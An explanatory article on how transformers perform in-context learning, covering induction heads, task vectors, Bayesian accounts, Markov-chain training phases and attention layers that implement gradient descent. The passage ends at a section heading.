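# How transformers learn from their context: written reasoning steps, layer-by-layer inference and the circuits behind them

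## What is in-context learning, and where in a transformer could it happen?

In-context learning is a trained model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt, the text a user supplies, while its weights stay fixed. The weights are numbers, often billions of them, that are adjusted during training and determine how the model turns text into a prediction. Research on how this works deals almost entirely with transformers, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other current AI assistants.

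Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, give the example prompt "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", which pairs two French words with their English translations and leaves a third untranslated. A large language model continues with "dog", although the prompt never mentions translation. Each completed pair is called a demonstration, and the unfinished item at the end is called the query.

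Ordinary training, by contrast, changes the network's weights. It repeatedly compares the network's output with the right answer and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Pretraining does this on a very large body of text, and fine-tuning continues it on a smaller, more specific set. Those changes last, whereas in-context learning leaves the weights as they were, so the same model given "chien →" in a fresh prompt has no trace of the earlier pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes the weights as storing a general procedure acquired in pretraining, and the activations, the temporary numbers computed as the model processes a prompt, as storing whatever is specific to the current task. The interesting claim, Zhao cautions, is that a model can infer a hidden rule from a handful of examples and apply it to a new case, not merely that its output depends on the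 prompt, which is true of every language model.

According to *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026), researchers first demonstrated in-context learning systematically in large language models such as GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020. The original definition covered plain instructions as well as examples, and *Nested Learning* (2025) criticizes later theory for narrowing it to transformers trained to predict the next token. Some researchers use a broader definition than the original and include any prediction that improves as the prompt gets longer. Experiments on the mechanism mostly use examples, which researchers can count, swap or hide.

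### One forward pass

A transformer produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary, which typically has 50,000 to 100,000 entries, according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026). A forward pass is the computation that predicts the next token from the tokens so far.

It begins with a lookup table that turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Meta's Llama-3, by Krishnamurthy's figures). This vector starts off the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. The stream then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer consists of an attention block and a feedforward block, and each block adds its output to the stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the two additions in layer ℓ roughly as follows,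 leaving out a rescaling step:

h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + Feedforward(h′(ℓ))

Because each block adds its output to the stream, the final vector equals the original embedding plus the sum of the blocks' outputs. Researchers rely heavily on this to examine what a single component contributed.

Information moves from one token position to another in the attention blocks, each of which contains several attention heads working in parallel. From the vector at each position, a head computes three shorter vectors: a query (unrelated to the query at the end of the prompt), a key and a value. To update position t, the head takes the dot product of t's query with the key at every position up to and including t, and divides each result by the square root of the number of entries in each vector. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. The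 head then takes the weighted average of the values and multiplies it by a matrix that returns it to the size of the stream. Positions after t get a weight of zero, so information only flows forwards through the text. What a head does depends on which matches it has learned to make. An induction head, for instance, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and retrieves what followed it.

The feedforward block has no access to other positions. It multiplies the vector at one position by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. Barez and colleagues summarise the usual view that attention routes and combines information across positions, while the feedforward blocks transform it and often retrieve stored facts.

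After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the system samples a token from them. It appends that token to the text and runs all the layers again with the same weights.

### Two places for a second step

Many tasks need more than one operation. *Internal Chain-of-Thought* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies composite tasks, in which a model must apply two simpler functions in sequence. In one of these tasks, which we use as a running example, the model must find the antonym of a word and then capitalize it, so "fast" becomes "slow" and then "Slow". The prompts contain five demonstrations that show only inputs and final outputs, in the form "hot → Cold", so the model never sees the intermediate word.

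The task is trivial for a person, but it is useful because each partial answer is recognisable. A model that only found the antonym would produce "slow", and one that only capitalised the word would produce "Fast".

The two steps could happen inside a single forward pass, spread over the layers. The residual stream at the final position might represent "slow" in the middle layers, and later layers might convert that to "Slow". But the model could also capitalise first, or work out the meaning and the capital letter in parallel and combine them at the end, or associate "fast" directly with "Slow" with no intermediate step. All of these would give the same output, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model used.

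The model can instead spread the steps over written tokens. It writes "slow", takes that token back in as input, and produces "Slow" in a later forward pass. Intermediate steps written out this way are called a chain of thought, and they can appear in the demonstrations, the model's answer or both. A demonstration with a chain of thought would read "hot → cold → Cold".

The two routes have different limits. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, point out that each layer reads only from the layer below, so information can travel at most L steps in one forward pass through a transformer with L layers. A longer prompt doesn't raise this limit. Writing a token and feeding it back adds another pass, so a chain of T tokens gives T passes in sequence. Thirty layers should be enough for a task with two steps, but a task whose number of steps grows with the input can outgrow any fixed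 number of layers. He and colleagues trained small transformers, most with four layers, to multiply together a long series of elements from a finite group (a set of operations, such as reshufflings of five objects, with a rule for combining any two). Models that wrote down the running product solved every length tested, from 8 to 128 elements. Erasing the written chain reduced accuracy to the level of guessing.

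They also differ in what an observer can see. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) treats each written token as a readable point between stretches of unreadable computation, and defines a model's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest such stretch. An observer needs interpretability tools to find a "slow" in the middle layers but can read a written one directly, although it might not be the real basis of the answer.

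### The standard laboratory task

Natural language makes in-context learning hard to study. The training text of a large language model surely contains French-English word lists, so a model that answers "dog" may have learned something from the two pairs in the prompt or may have identified a task it already knew. Garg and colleagues avoided this problem by training transformers from scratch on a task they designed.

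The researchers draw a random list of 20 coefficients, w, and keep it hidden from the model. They then draw random inputs x₁, x₂, …, each also a list of 20 numbers, and compute yᵢ = w·xᵢ, the sum of the products of matching entries. The prompt is the sequence x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, xₖ, yₖ followed by a new input, and the model has to predict its y. Every training prompt uses a freshly drawn w, so memorizing any single set of coefficients would not help. The main model has 12 layers and 9.5 million weights, which is tiny compared with language models, and was trained on about 32 million different functions. The researchers then froze its weights and tested it on new functions.

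Least squares is the natural baseline. This textbook method picks the coefficients that minimize the total squared error on the given pairs. With 20 noise-free pairs and 20 unknowns, it recovers w exactly. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 pairs and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1.

Memorization can't explain this. Garg and colleagues calculated that a model that picked the best of all 32 million coefficient lists from its training would still have an error of about 0.2. The trained model also handled some kinds of unfamiliar prompt. When every demonstration input came from one corner of the space and the query usually lay elsewhere, its error after 40 pairs was only 0.004, so it wasn't simply copying the y of the most similar example. But multiplying the inputs by three raised the error to 0.58, so whatever procedure the model had learned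 was general only within limits.

The same approach works for harder functions, including decision trees and small two-layer neural networks, but researchers still favour linear functions. As Zhao explains, linear functions remove the meaning of words from the problem, and statisticians already know good methods for solving what remains: least squares when the data are clean, a variant called ridge regression when they are noisy, and gradient descent as a step-by-step approximation. Researchers can compare the transformer's predictions with those of each method and ask whether its layers carry out something like the steps of gradient descent.

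The task can't show how far the findings carry over to language models, which aren't trained on endless regression prompts. Garg and colleagues left that question open.

### Tools for looking inside

Matching the error of least squares says little about how a model gets there. Four tools supply most of the evidence about the inside.

In ablation, researchers remove a component, such as an attention head, by setting its output to zero or to its average value, and then run the model again. If the model now answers "slow" where it used to answer "Slow", the head mattered for the capital letter. If the answer doesn't change, the head may still have contributed to it, because other components sometimes compensate for the missing one.

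Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with the corresponding activation from another run. A researcher could record the residual stream at layer 15 while the model processes "hot", insert it at the same place in a run on "fast", and see whether the answer changes from "Slow" to "Cold". If it does, that is direct evidence that the activation at that place affects the output. It doesn't show how the information is represented there, and other routes through the network may carry it too. The work on task vectors, which are activations that summarise the task shown in a prompt, also relies on patching.

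A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations, such as the antonym of the input word. High accuracy shows that the information can be recovered from the activations, but not that the model uses it. Later layers may ignore the information, or the probe may rely on something that only correlates with the property.

The logit lens decodes a middle layer's residual stream as if it were the final one, by applying the output matrix early. In the running example, one would look for "slow" in the middle layers and "Slow" in later ones. The method takes little compute and its results are easy to read, but middle layers may hold information in a form the output matrix can't decode, so failing to find "slow" proves little. Finding it gives only correlational evidence that the model uses it. The tuned lens, a refinement, trains a separate translation for each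 layer. Barez and colleagues report that it tends to skip over intermediate computation even more than the logit lens does, which is a serious drawback when looking for intermediate steps.

Researchers use probes and lenses to find candidates, and ablation and patching to test whether they matter. Even these tests rarely give a complete account. Barez and colleagues estimate that identified circuits (sets of connected components said to produce a behaviour) typically explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in that behaviour.

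### Three kinds of claim

Papers in this field often state their results in similar words while claiming quite different things.

Some results show that a transformer *could* compute something, usually by choosing weights by hand that make the layers carry out a given algorithm. Zhao describes general results of this type, in which a large enough transformer can approximate a wide range of learning rules that map a whole prompt to a prediction. These results prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Impossibility proofs do apply to trained transformers, because they hold for every setting of the weights. The ceiling that He and colleagues derive is a limit of this kind.

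Other papers show that a particular *trained* transformer does something. For these papers, it matters whether the evidence is about behaviour or mechanism. Garg and colleagues showed that their model predicts about as well as least squares, but several different internal procedures could produce predictions that good. The tools described above are needed to determine which one the model uses.

The most ambitious claim is that a *large language model*, trained on ordinary text, does this. Small models trained on one artificial task are good evidence of what training can produce, but a language model is trained on different data and must learn many other things, so it may solve the same problem another way. Yang and colleagues test their claim directly on four language models with roughly 3 to 8 billion weights. These models are much closer to the systems people use, though still much smaller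 than the largest. Barez and colleagues warn that an intervention that works in one model may fail in another.

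## Does the model copy from the context or recognise the task?

Trained transformers contain mechanisms both for copying from the context and for recognising the task. The first circuit that researchers found for in-context learning is a copying circuit, and for several years it was the leading explanation of the whole ability. But a model that translates "chien" as "dog" after two French-English demonstrations hasn't copied the answer, because "dog" appears nowhere in the prompt. The main rival explanation is that the demonstrations help the model recognise which task it faces, and it then applies a skill it already has. How much each mechanism contributes is an open question, and the answer depends on the training data, the task and how researchers measure in-context learning.

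### The induction circuit

Suppose a model has read the sequence A B C A B and must predict the next token. C is a sensible guess because it followed B last time. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two attention heads in different layers produce this guess.

1. The first is a previous-token head. At every position it attends to the position just before and copies that token's identity into the residual stream. The stream at the third position now holds "C" and also "preceded by B". At the second position it holds "B, preceded by A", and at the fourth "A, preceded by C".
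2. The second is the induction head, which sits in a later layer. At the fifth position it computes its query from the current token, B. It computes its keys from the information that the previous-token head wrote. The query therefore matches the key at the third position, the only one with a B before it.
3. The value at the third position carries the token C itself. The induction head copies this to the fifth position, which raises the logit of C.

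The rule works for any A, B and C, including random tokens that never occurred together in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore identify induction heads by how they behave on repeated random sequences.

One ordinary layer can't do this. All the heads in the first layer read the same initial vectors, so the key at the third position depends only on C and its position, not on the B before it. A head could still match the second B with the first one, but it would then retrieve B.

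Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the architecture. In their modified transformers, each head blends the key at position j with the key at position j−1, in a proportion that training sets:

k′(j) = σ(α)·k(j) + (1 − σ(α))·k(j−1)

Here σ(α) is a number between 0 and 1. One-layer models normally show little in-context learning, but they acquired it with this change. The circuit therefore needs a key that contains information about two neighbouring tokens, and models usually get one by using a second layer. GPT-2 seems to use a different arrangement that also requires two layers, in which an early head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and a later head attends to the position right after that copy.

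### From repeated tokens to few-shot tasks

Olsson and colleagues made the case for induction heads in 2022 by following 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning by comparing a model's loss (its penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability) at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. In every model with more than one layer, the gap widened abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, the unit of loss. Induction heads formed during the same period. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing the repeated name "Dursleys". They also became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

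Timing alone is weak evidence, because a model could also first learn to combine heads across layers in the same window, which would make other circuits possible too. In small models without feedforward blocks, Olsson and colleagues also removed the induction heads, and almost all of the in-context learning disappeared. They did not run this experiment on their largest models and rated the evidence there as correlational.

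Researchers found induction heads in a 13-billion-weight model that matched on more than identical tokens. One prompt contained lines such as "July bird: 0" and "January kiwi: 1", where the digit depended on whether the line paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. At the colon, one head put about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines in the same category as the current one. Such a head can find the correct label for a new item only if that label is already in the prompt.

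Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, later ablated heads in two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They ranked the heads by how strongly each showed the induction pattern on repeated random tokens. In one task, the model had to label four-letter sequences "Foo" if they repeated a pair, as in X H X H, and "Bar" otherwise. With ten demonstrations, Llama was right 91.3 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Its accuracy fell to 59.7 per cent when they replaced the outputs of the top 1 per cent of induction heads, about ten of 1,024, with their averages. Doing the same to random heads from the same layers reduced accuracy to 85.9 per cent.

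Crosbie and Shutova then kept the induction heads but blocked their attention to tokens that had followed similar ones. Accuracy fell to 65.3 per cent, nearly as far as with the heads removed, so the heads do seem to matter because of this matching. They also mattered in ordinary language tasks. When Llama had to tell subjective from objective sentences, removing the top 1 per cent of induction heads cut the benefit of having ten demonstrations by 63.8 per cent, against 11.8 per cent for random heads. Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models*, similarly found that a model that reads text aloud no longer learned from demonstrations at all without its top induction heads.

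### Soft matching

Literal copying is a poor way to predict most sequences, because the same token can have several possible successors. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, study the circuit on Markov chains, random sequences in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the last k tokens. Counting what followed each earlier occurrence of those k tokens fails as a way to estimate these probabilities when k is large, because exact matches become rare and any token that hasn't yet followed them gets a probability of zero. Older language models built on such counts, known as n-gram models, dealt with this by smoothing, which means they also used shorter matches and gave every token a small extra count.

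D'Angelo and colleagues prove that a two-layer attention-only transformer can do both. It needs k copying heads in the first layer and one matching head in the second, and it then gives token m the probability

P(m) = [e^κ/|V| + Σ_M e^(β_M)·N_M(m)] / [e^κ + Σ_M e^(β_M)·N_M]

M is a set of places at which an earlier context agrees with the current one. N_M is the number of earlier contexts that agree at exactly those places, and N_M(m) is the number of those followed by m. β_M sets the weight of such a match, and |V| is the vocabulary size. The κ terms are present only if the sequence opens with a special start token. Attention to that token adds the same small amount to every possible continuation.

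In the sequence A B C A B, with k = 1 and no start token, one earlier context matches the current B, and C follows it. The other three contexts don't match, and B, A and B follow them. If a match has 20 times the weight of a non-match, the model gives C a probability of 20/23 (87 per cent), B 2/23 (9 per cent) and A 1/23 (4 per cent). As the relative weight of a match grows, the probability of C approaches 1 and the circuit becomes the strict copier described above.

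D'Angelo and colleagues also trained transformers on these sequences and found the predicted attention patterns. The models matched or beat the classical counting methods wherever smoothing was useful. An induction head can therefore be a reasonable statistical estimator, though this evidence comes from artificial sequences, not language models.

### Moving a task from one prompt to another

If a model recognises the task, it should represent the task in a way that doesn't depend on the query. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, looked for such a representation by activation patching. They gave a model demonstrations such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green", followed by a dummy query, "Plum →", and recorded the residual stream at the final arrow in a middle layer. Then they ran the model on "Corn →" with no demonstrations and replaced the vector at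 the arrow, in the same layer, with the recorded one.

The recorded vector can't contain anything about corn, because the model hadn't yet processed that word. In the second run, the later layers can't attend to the demonstrations, because the prompt contains none. If the model still answers "Yellow", the vector must have carried the task.

Across 18 simple tasks and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion weights, the procedure kept about 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning. Without the vector or the demonstrations, the models reached only 10 to 20 per cent. When Hendel and colleagues kept demonstrations that mapped each letter to the next one but inserted a vector for converting to upper case, the model gave the upper-case answer 77 per cent of the time. Decoding the vectors with the logit lens sometimes produced a description of the task. For French-to-English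 translation, for example, "English" was among the top ten tokens, although the word never appeared in the prompt.

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) averaged each attention head's output over many prompts for one task. They then shuffled the answers in the demonstrations, so that the prompt no longer showed the task, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the intact prompts. A few heads, mainly in the early-middle layers, did the most to restore the correct answer. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, they added up the top ten heads' average outputs on a task and called the sum a function vector, which is a task vector in the sense used here.

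Adding this vector to GPT-J about a third of the way through its layers raised its average accuracy on six tasks, with no demonstrations in the prompt, from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent. In the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2, accuracy rose from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent. These figures cover only queries that the model answers correctly when it has ten demonstrations. The vectors also worked in running text. When GPT-J continued "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", the antonym of x appeared in 0.3 per cent of continuations without the vector and 67.7 per cent with it.

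A task vector seems to trigger a skill rather than contain it. Todd and colleagues found that it had much less effect in late layers, probably because too few layers remained to carry out the task. This fits the translation example, where the demonstrations establish that the task is French to English and the word "dog" comes from the weights.

The result holds for more than one way of finding the vectors. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) extracts them from how far each head's output on a task deviates from its predicted average, without searching through patching experiments. How a transformer builds the vector is less clear. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that it is a linear combination of the demonstrations. Some tasks may not have a task vector. *Task Vectors in In-Context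 Learning* (2025) counts one as formed only if inserting it works nearly as well as the full prompt and better than no demonstrations. Hendel and colleagues tested only tasks with one-token answers and expected that more complex tasks might not fit into a single vector.

### The Bayesian account

There was already a theory of task recognition before anyone had extracted a task vector. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, begin with the fact that documents are coherent. A biography tends to remain a biography, so a model that works out what kind of document it is reading will predict the next word better. Xie and colleagues call this unobserved property a concept, and it is a latent variable in the usual statistical sense. When the model later reads a prompt, it infers the concept that the demonstrations share. In symbols:

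p(answer | prompt) = Σ_c p(answer | query, c) · p(c | prompt)

The last factor is the probability of concept c given the prompt. Each new demonstration lowers the probability of concepts that fit the examples poorly, until one concept dominates the sum.

Xie and colleagues generated a small artificial dataset with this structure, and both transformers and LSTMs trained on it learned in context. LSTMs are an older type of network that processes text in sequence and doesn't rely on attention heads. The theory therefore describes which predictions a model should make, but not which circuit makes them. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) lists two further gaps: how pretraining gives a model its concepts, and how demonstrations identify the right one. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes later theoretical work that relaxes some of the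 original assumptions. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian model to interventions that add a vector to a model's activations, such as inserting a task vector.

The Bayesian account covers both copying and recognition, though people often take it to favour recognition. If the possible concepts are a short list of familiar tasks, the formula amounts to recognising one of them. If they are all possible Markov chains, with every set of next-token probabilities equally likely beforehand, the optimal prediction comes from counting how often each token followed the current context and adding one to each count. D'Angelo and colleagues show that an induction circuit with a start token can compute this prediction exactly. So evidence that a model's predictions are close to Bayesian doesn't settle which mechanism it uses.

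The formula does make a useful prediction about prompts that fit more than one type of task. Deora, Vasudeva and Behnia (2025) trained transformers on mixtures of simple and complex task families, where the complex family could reproduce anything in the simple one. For example, a Markov chain that uses the last three tokens can reproduce one that uses only the last token by ignoring the other two. When the data came from the simple family, the models consistently predicted as if they had identified that family, although the complex one fitted equally well.

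A small calculation shows why Bayesian inference has this effect. Suppose the simple family has 4 possible rules and the complex family has 64, including the same 4. The two families are equally likely at first, as are the rules within each family. Suppose also that the prompt is consistent with only one rule, which both families contain. That rule had a prior probability of 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 as a member of the simple family and 1/2 × 1/64 = 1/128 as a member of the complex one. The simple family is now 16 times as likely as the complex one, with no explicit penalty for complexity. Deora and colleagues saw the same tendency in GPT-4 on tasks with Boolean functions (rules that turn true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false output), but they present this only as a case study.

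### A small transformer that does both

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) gives the clearest account of when a network copies and when it recognises. The researchers trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains with 10 states, in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain is a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to every possible next state. The researchers drew a fixed set of K tables at random and generated every training sequence from one of them. They then tested the networks on new sequences, both from these chains and from chains not used in training.

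A smaller example has only two states, A and B, and two training chains. The alternating chain switches states 90 per cent of the time, and the sticky chain stays in the same state 90 per cent of the time. The prompt is A B A A B A.

B followed A twice and A followed A once, so a network that counts transitions gives B a probability of 67 per cent. A network that recognises chains compares how likely the sequence is under each of the two it has learned. Four of the five transitions are switches, so the sequence has a probability of 0.9⁴ × 0.1 ≈ 0.066 under the alternating chain and 0.1⁴ × 0.9 ≈ 0.00009 under the sticky one. It is 729 times as likely under the alternating chain, so this network gives B a probability of 90 per cent.

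If the sequence comes from the alternating chain, the recognising network reaches the right answer after six states, and the counting network would need a much longer prompt to get as close. If the sequence instead comes from a new chain that switches 60 per cent of the time, the counting network's prediction approaches 60 per cent as the prompt grows. The recognising network keeps predicting 90 per cent, because it assigns more and more probability to the alternating chain.

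Each strategy also has a cruder version that considers only how often each state occurs. Four of the six states are A, so the cruder form of counting gives B a 33 per cent chance. Both known chains spend half their time in each state, so these frequencies can't distinguish them. The cruder form of recognition therefore averages the two chains and gives B a 50 per cent chance. Gibson and colleagues compared their networks with all four strategies and found that each describes a distinct phase of training.

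| Phase | Strategy | Probability of B in the example |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Count how often each state occurs | 33% |
| G2 | Count what followed the current state | 67% |
| M1 | Recognise a known chain from its state frequencies | 50% |
| M2 | Recognise a known chain from its transitions | 90% |

The network began training in G1 at almost every value of K. With few chains, it moved to M1 and then gradually to M2, while with many it jumped straight to G2. For values in between, it entered G2 first and drifted into M2 if training continued, losing its ability to handle new chains.

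To find the circuits, Gibson and colleagues replaced the signal from one block to another with its average and measured how much the predictions changed. The G2 network used the induction circuit. Its first attention block read the previous state, and its second found earlier occurrences of the current state and averaged what came after them.

The M2 network began the same way, with each position reading the state before it, but then did something else. The first feedforward block encoded each pair of neighbouring states as a vector, λ. The second attention block averaged these vectors over the whole sequence, without looking for matches. The second feedforward block decoded the average, φ, together with the current state:

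φ = (1/n) · Σ λ(s(i−1), s(i))

prediction = ψ(s(n), φ)

The encoding λ has to be nonlinear, so the circuit needs a feedforward block. If λ simply added a vector for the first state to a vector for the second, the average would depend only on how often each state occurs. In the two-state example, it couldn't distinguish the alternating chain from the sticky one.

The average φ behaves like the task vectors in language models. When the researchers took φ from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it while the network read a sequence from another, the predictions followed the first chain. Linear probes suggested that φ encodes the probability of each known chain, the factor p(c | prompt) in the Bayesian formula, rather than the transition counts.

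### The two thresholds

Two values of K separate these outcomes, and Gibson and colleagues trace them to different causes. The first, about 94 chains, comes from a race between circuits. Learning to recognise the chains takes longer when there are more of them, while the induction circuit takes about the same time to form at any K. The circuit that predicts better early on gets more influence over the output and therefore a larger share of later weight updates, so a small lead tends to grow. At K = 94, networks that differed only in their random starting weights either formed an induction circuit fairly early or didn't form one during the experiment.

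Two interventions support this explanation. Slowing only the induction circuit's learning roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the network the identity of the chain, which made memorising easier, raised the threshold about tenfold.

The second threshold, at roughly 7,000 chains, seems to be a limit on capacity. Above it the network apparently can't store enough tables for recognition to beat counting, so it stays in G2. This number is less certain because training runs are finite, so Gibson and colleagues had to extrapolate it from the time networks spent in G2 before they began to memorise. A second method gave about 5,000. In a simplified version of the recognition circuit, the limit depended mostly on the size of the task vector and the power of the block that decodes it.

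Surprisingly, the stripped-down version predicted well on new chains without any induction head when it had very diverse training data and a task vector of at least about 100 numbers, enough to hold a whole 10-by-10 table. Finding a task vector in a language model therefore doesn't prove that the model has merely looked up a familiar task, because the vector could also carry statistics that the model has just gathered from the prompt.

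The jump into G2 resembles the sudden change that Olsson and colleagues saw in language models, and Gibson and colleagues can partly explain it. A head that reads the previous state helps little until a later head uses that information, and the later head has little to match until it receives it. Both start to grow only because of weak statistical biases in the data. Once they are large enough to reinforce each other, the loss drops sharply. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) find in *Phase Transitions in Attention* that softmax also contributes. In a one-layer network that only has to copy the previous token, the right attention pattern appears in a single jump as the amount of training data increases, but it develops gradually if they remove the softmax.

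### Which heads matter in language models?

Language models are trained on a far wider range of data than Gibson's transformers, and they contain both induction heads and heads that carry task vectors. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They scored every head for induction on repeated random tokens, and used Todd and colleagues' method to score how well it carried task vectors. They then selected the top 2 per cent of heads on each measure.

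The induction heads and task-vector heads hardly overlapped. Seven models had no head in both groups, and in the others the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. But in most models the typical task-vector head also scored high on induction, at around the 90th to 95th percentile. Removing the strongest induction heads therefore also removes some heads that carry task information, which could make induction look more important than it is.

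Yin and Steinhardt corrected for this by removing induction heads only if they weren't among the top task-vector heads, and task-vector heads only if they weren't among the top induction heads. They measured accuracy on 19 language tasks that they hadn't used to identify the task-vector heads, with ten demonstrations in each prompt. In models with more than a billion weights, removing pure induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing pure task-vector heads reduced accuracy substantially, and the difference between the two effects grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two effects were about equal.

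This undermines the claim that induction heads are the main mechanism of few-shot learning, at least for tasks like these. It is compatible with most of what Olsson and colleagues observed, because they measured the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. When Yin and Steinhardt used that measure, induction heads had the larger effect in their mid-sized and larger models, though that advantage shrank with scale. The 500th token of a document is presumably easier to predict largely because names and phrases recur. Copying helps with predicting those, but much less with producing the antonym of a new word.

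The results of Crosbie and Shutova are harder to reconcile. They did measure few-shot accuracy, and ten induction heads made a very large difference to it. This is probably partly because they didn't exclude heads that also carried task vectors. Their blocking experiment doesn't remove this doubt, since it cut off attention to the labels in the demonstrations, and the heads that Todd and colleagues identified also attend mainly to the demonstrated answers. The tasks differ too. Most of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks use knowledge that the model already has, but no model learns in pretraining that X H X H is a "Foo", so it has to get the link between pattern and label from the prompt.

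Their comparison also somewhat favours task-vector heads. They selected those heads for their effect on few-shot answers, though on other tasks, and selected induction heads for their behaviour on random tokens. We would therefore expect task-vector heads to matter more for few-shot answers. The more informative result is that removing pure induction heads had almost no effect.

Induction heads may still help a model to develop task-vector heads during training. In the seven models whose training Yin and Steinhardt could follow, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and task-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the later task-vector heads began with high induction scores, which fell as their task-vector scores rose, and no head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the simpler mechanism helps the model to learn the more complex one. However,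 some task-vector heads never showed any induction, so an individual head doesn't need to start with it. A more direct test would be to suppress induction heads during training and see whether task-vector heads still form.

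## Do the layers run a learning algorithm such as gradient descent?

In small transformers trained only on regression problems, the layers carry out something very close to a learning algorithm. There is much less evidence that language models do the same.

The idea grew out of Garg and colleagues' regression task. Neither copying nor memorization explains their transformer's accuracy, so the forward pass may fit a small model to the demonstrations and apply it to the query. Gradient descent is a natural candidate for the fitting method because it approaches the least-squares answer by repeating one simple step, and a transformer is a stack of similar layers.

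### One attention layer as one gradient step

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) shows that a single attention layer can carry out one step of gradient descent. The layer uses linear attention, which is attention without the softmax, so the dot products between queries and keys serve directly as weights. Each token position holds a whole demonstration, both x and y.

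Suppose we want to predict y as w·x, and measure the error on the demonstrations by ½·Σ(w·xᵢ − yᵢ)². One step of gradient descent with step size η changes w as follows:

w ← w + η·Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)·xᵢ

If w starts at zero, the first step gives w₁ = η·Σ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction for a query input x_q is then

w₁·x_q = η·Σ yᵢ·(xᵢ·x_q)

The right-hand side has the form of an attention head's output. The term xᵢ·x_q is the dot product of a key and a query, yᵢ is the value, and η is a scaling factor that the head's output matrix can supply.

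In the full construction, the key and query matrices keep only the x part of each token, and the value matrix keeps only y, with its sign reversed. The layer therefore changes the y entry at every position j:

yⱼ ← yⱼ − η·Σ yᵢ·(xᵢ·xⱼ) = yⱼ − w₁·xⱼ

At a demonstration, this leaves the part of y that w₁ doesn't yet explain. At the query, the y entry starts at zero, so this leaves the negative of the prediction, and a final matrix flips the sign. The sums cover only the demonstrations, so the query position doesn't influence the others.

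The layer changes the data instead of storing a model, so the coefficients w₁ never appear in the residual stream. The next gradient step depends only on the inputs and the unexplained parts of y, both of which the tokens now hold. A second layer with the same weights therefore carries out the second step.

With the demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query 3 and a step size of 0.1, the first sum is 2×1 + 4×2 = 10, so w₁ = 0.1×10 = 1 and the first prediction is 1×3 = 3. The table shows how the y entries change over three layers.

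| | y entry at x = 1 | y entry at x = 2 | y entry at the query, x = 3 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 1 | 2 | −3 | 3 |
| After layer 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −4.5 | 4.5 |
| After layer 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −5.25 | 5.25 |

Each layer halves the remaining error, because 1 − 0.1×(1² + 2²) = 0.5, and the predictions approach the correct answer, 6. (Von Oswald and colleagues average the loss over the demonstrations, so in their notation this step size would be 0.2.)

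The step size works only for inputs of a certain scale. If every x were three times as large, each layer would multiply the error by 1 − 0.1×45 = −3.5, and the predictions would get worse with every layer. Garg and colleagues' transformer also did badly when they tripled the inputs. This result is consistent with a learned step size but isn't good evidence for one, because many other procedures would also fail on unfamiliar inputs.

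An ordinary prompt puts x and y in separate tokens, so the construction needs an earlier layer to combine them. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer, attention-only transformer on such prompts. Despite having two layers, it was only as accurate as one gradient step. Shortly before its accuracy jumped, the first layer's output became sensitive to the neighbouring token, which suggests that this layer had learned to pair each x with its y. This pairing resembles the induction circuit. Training worked only with a softmax in the first layer.

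### Which algorithm do trained transformers use?

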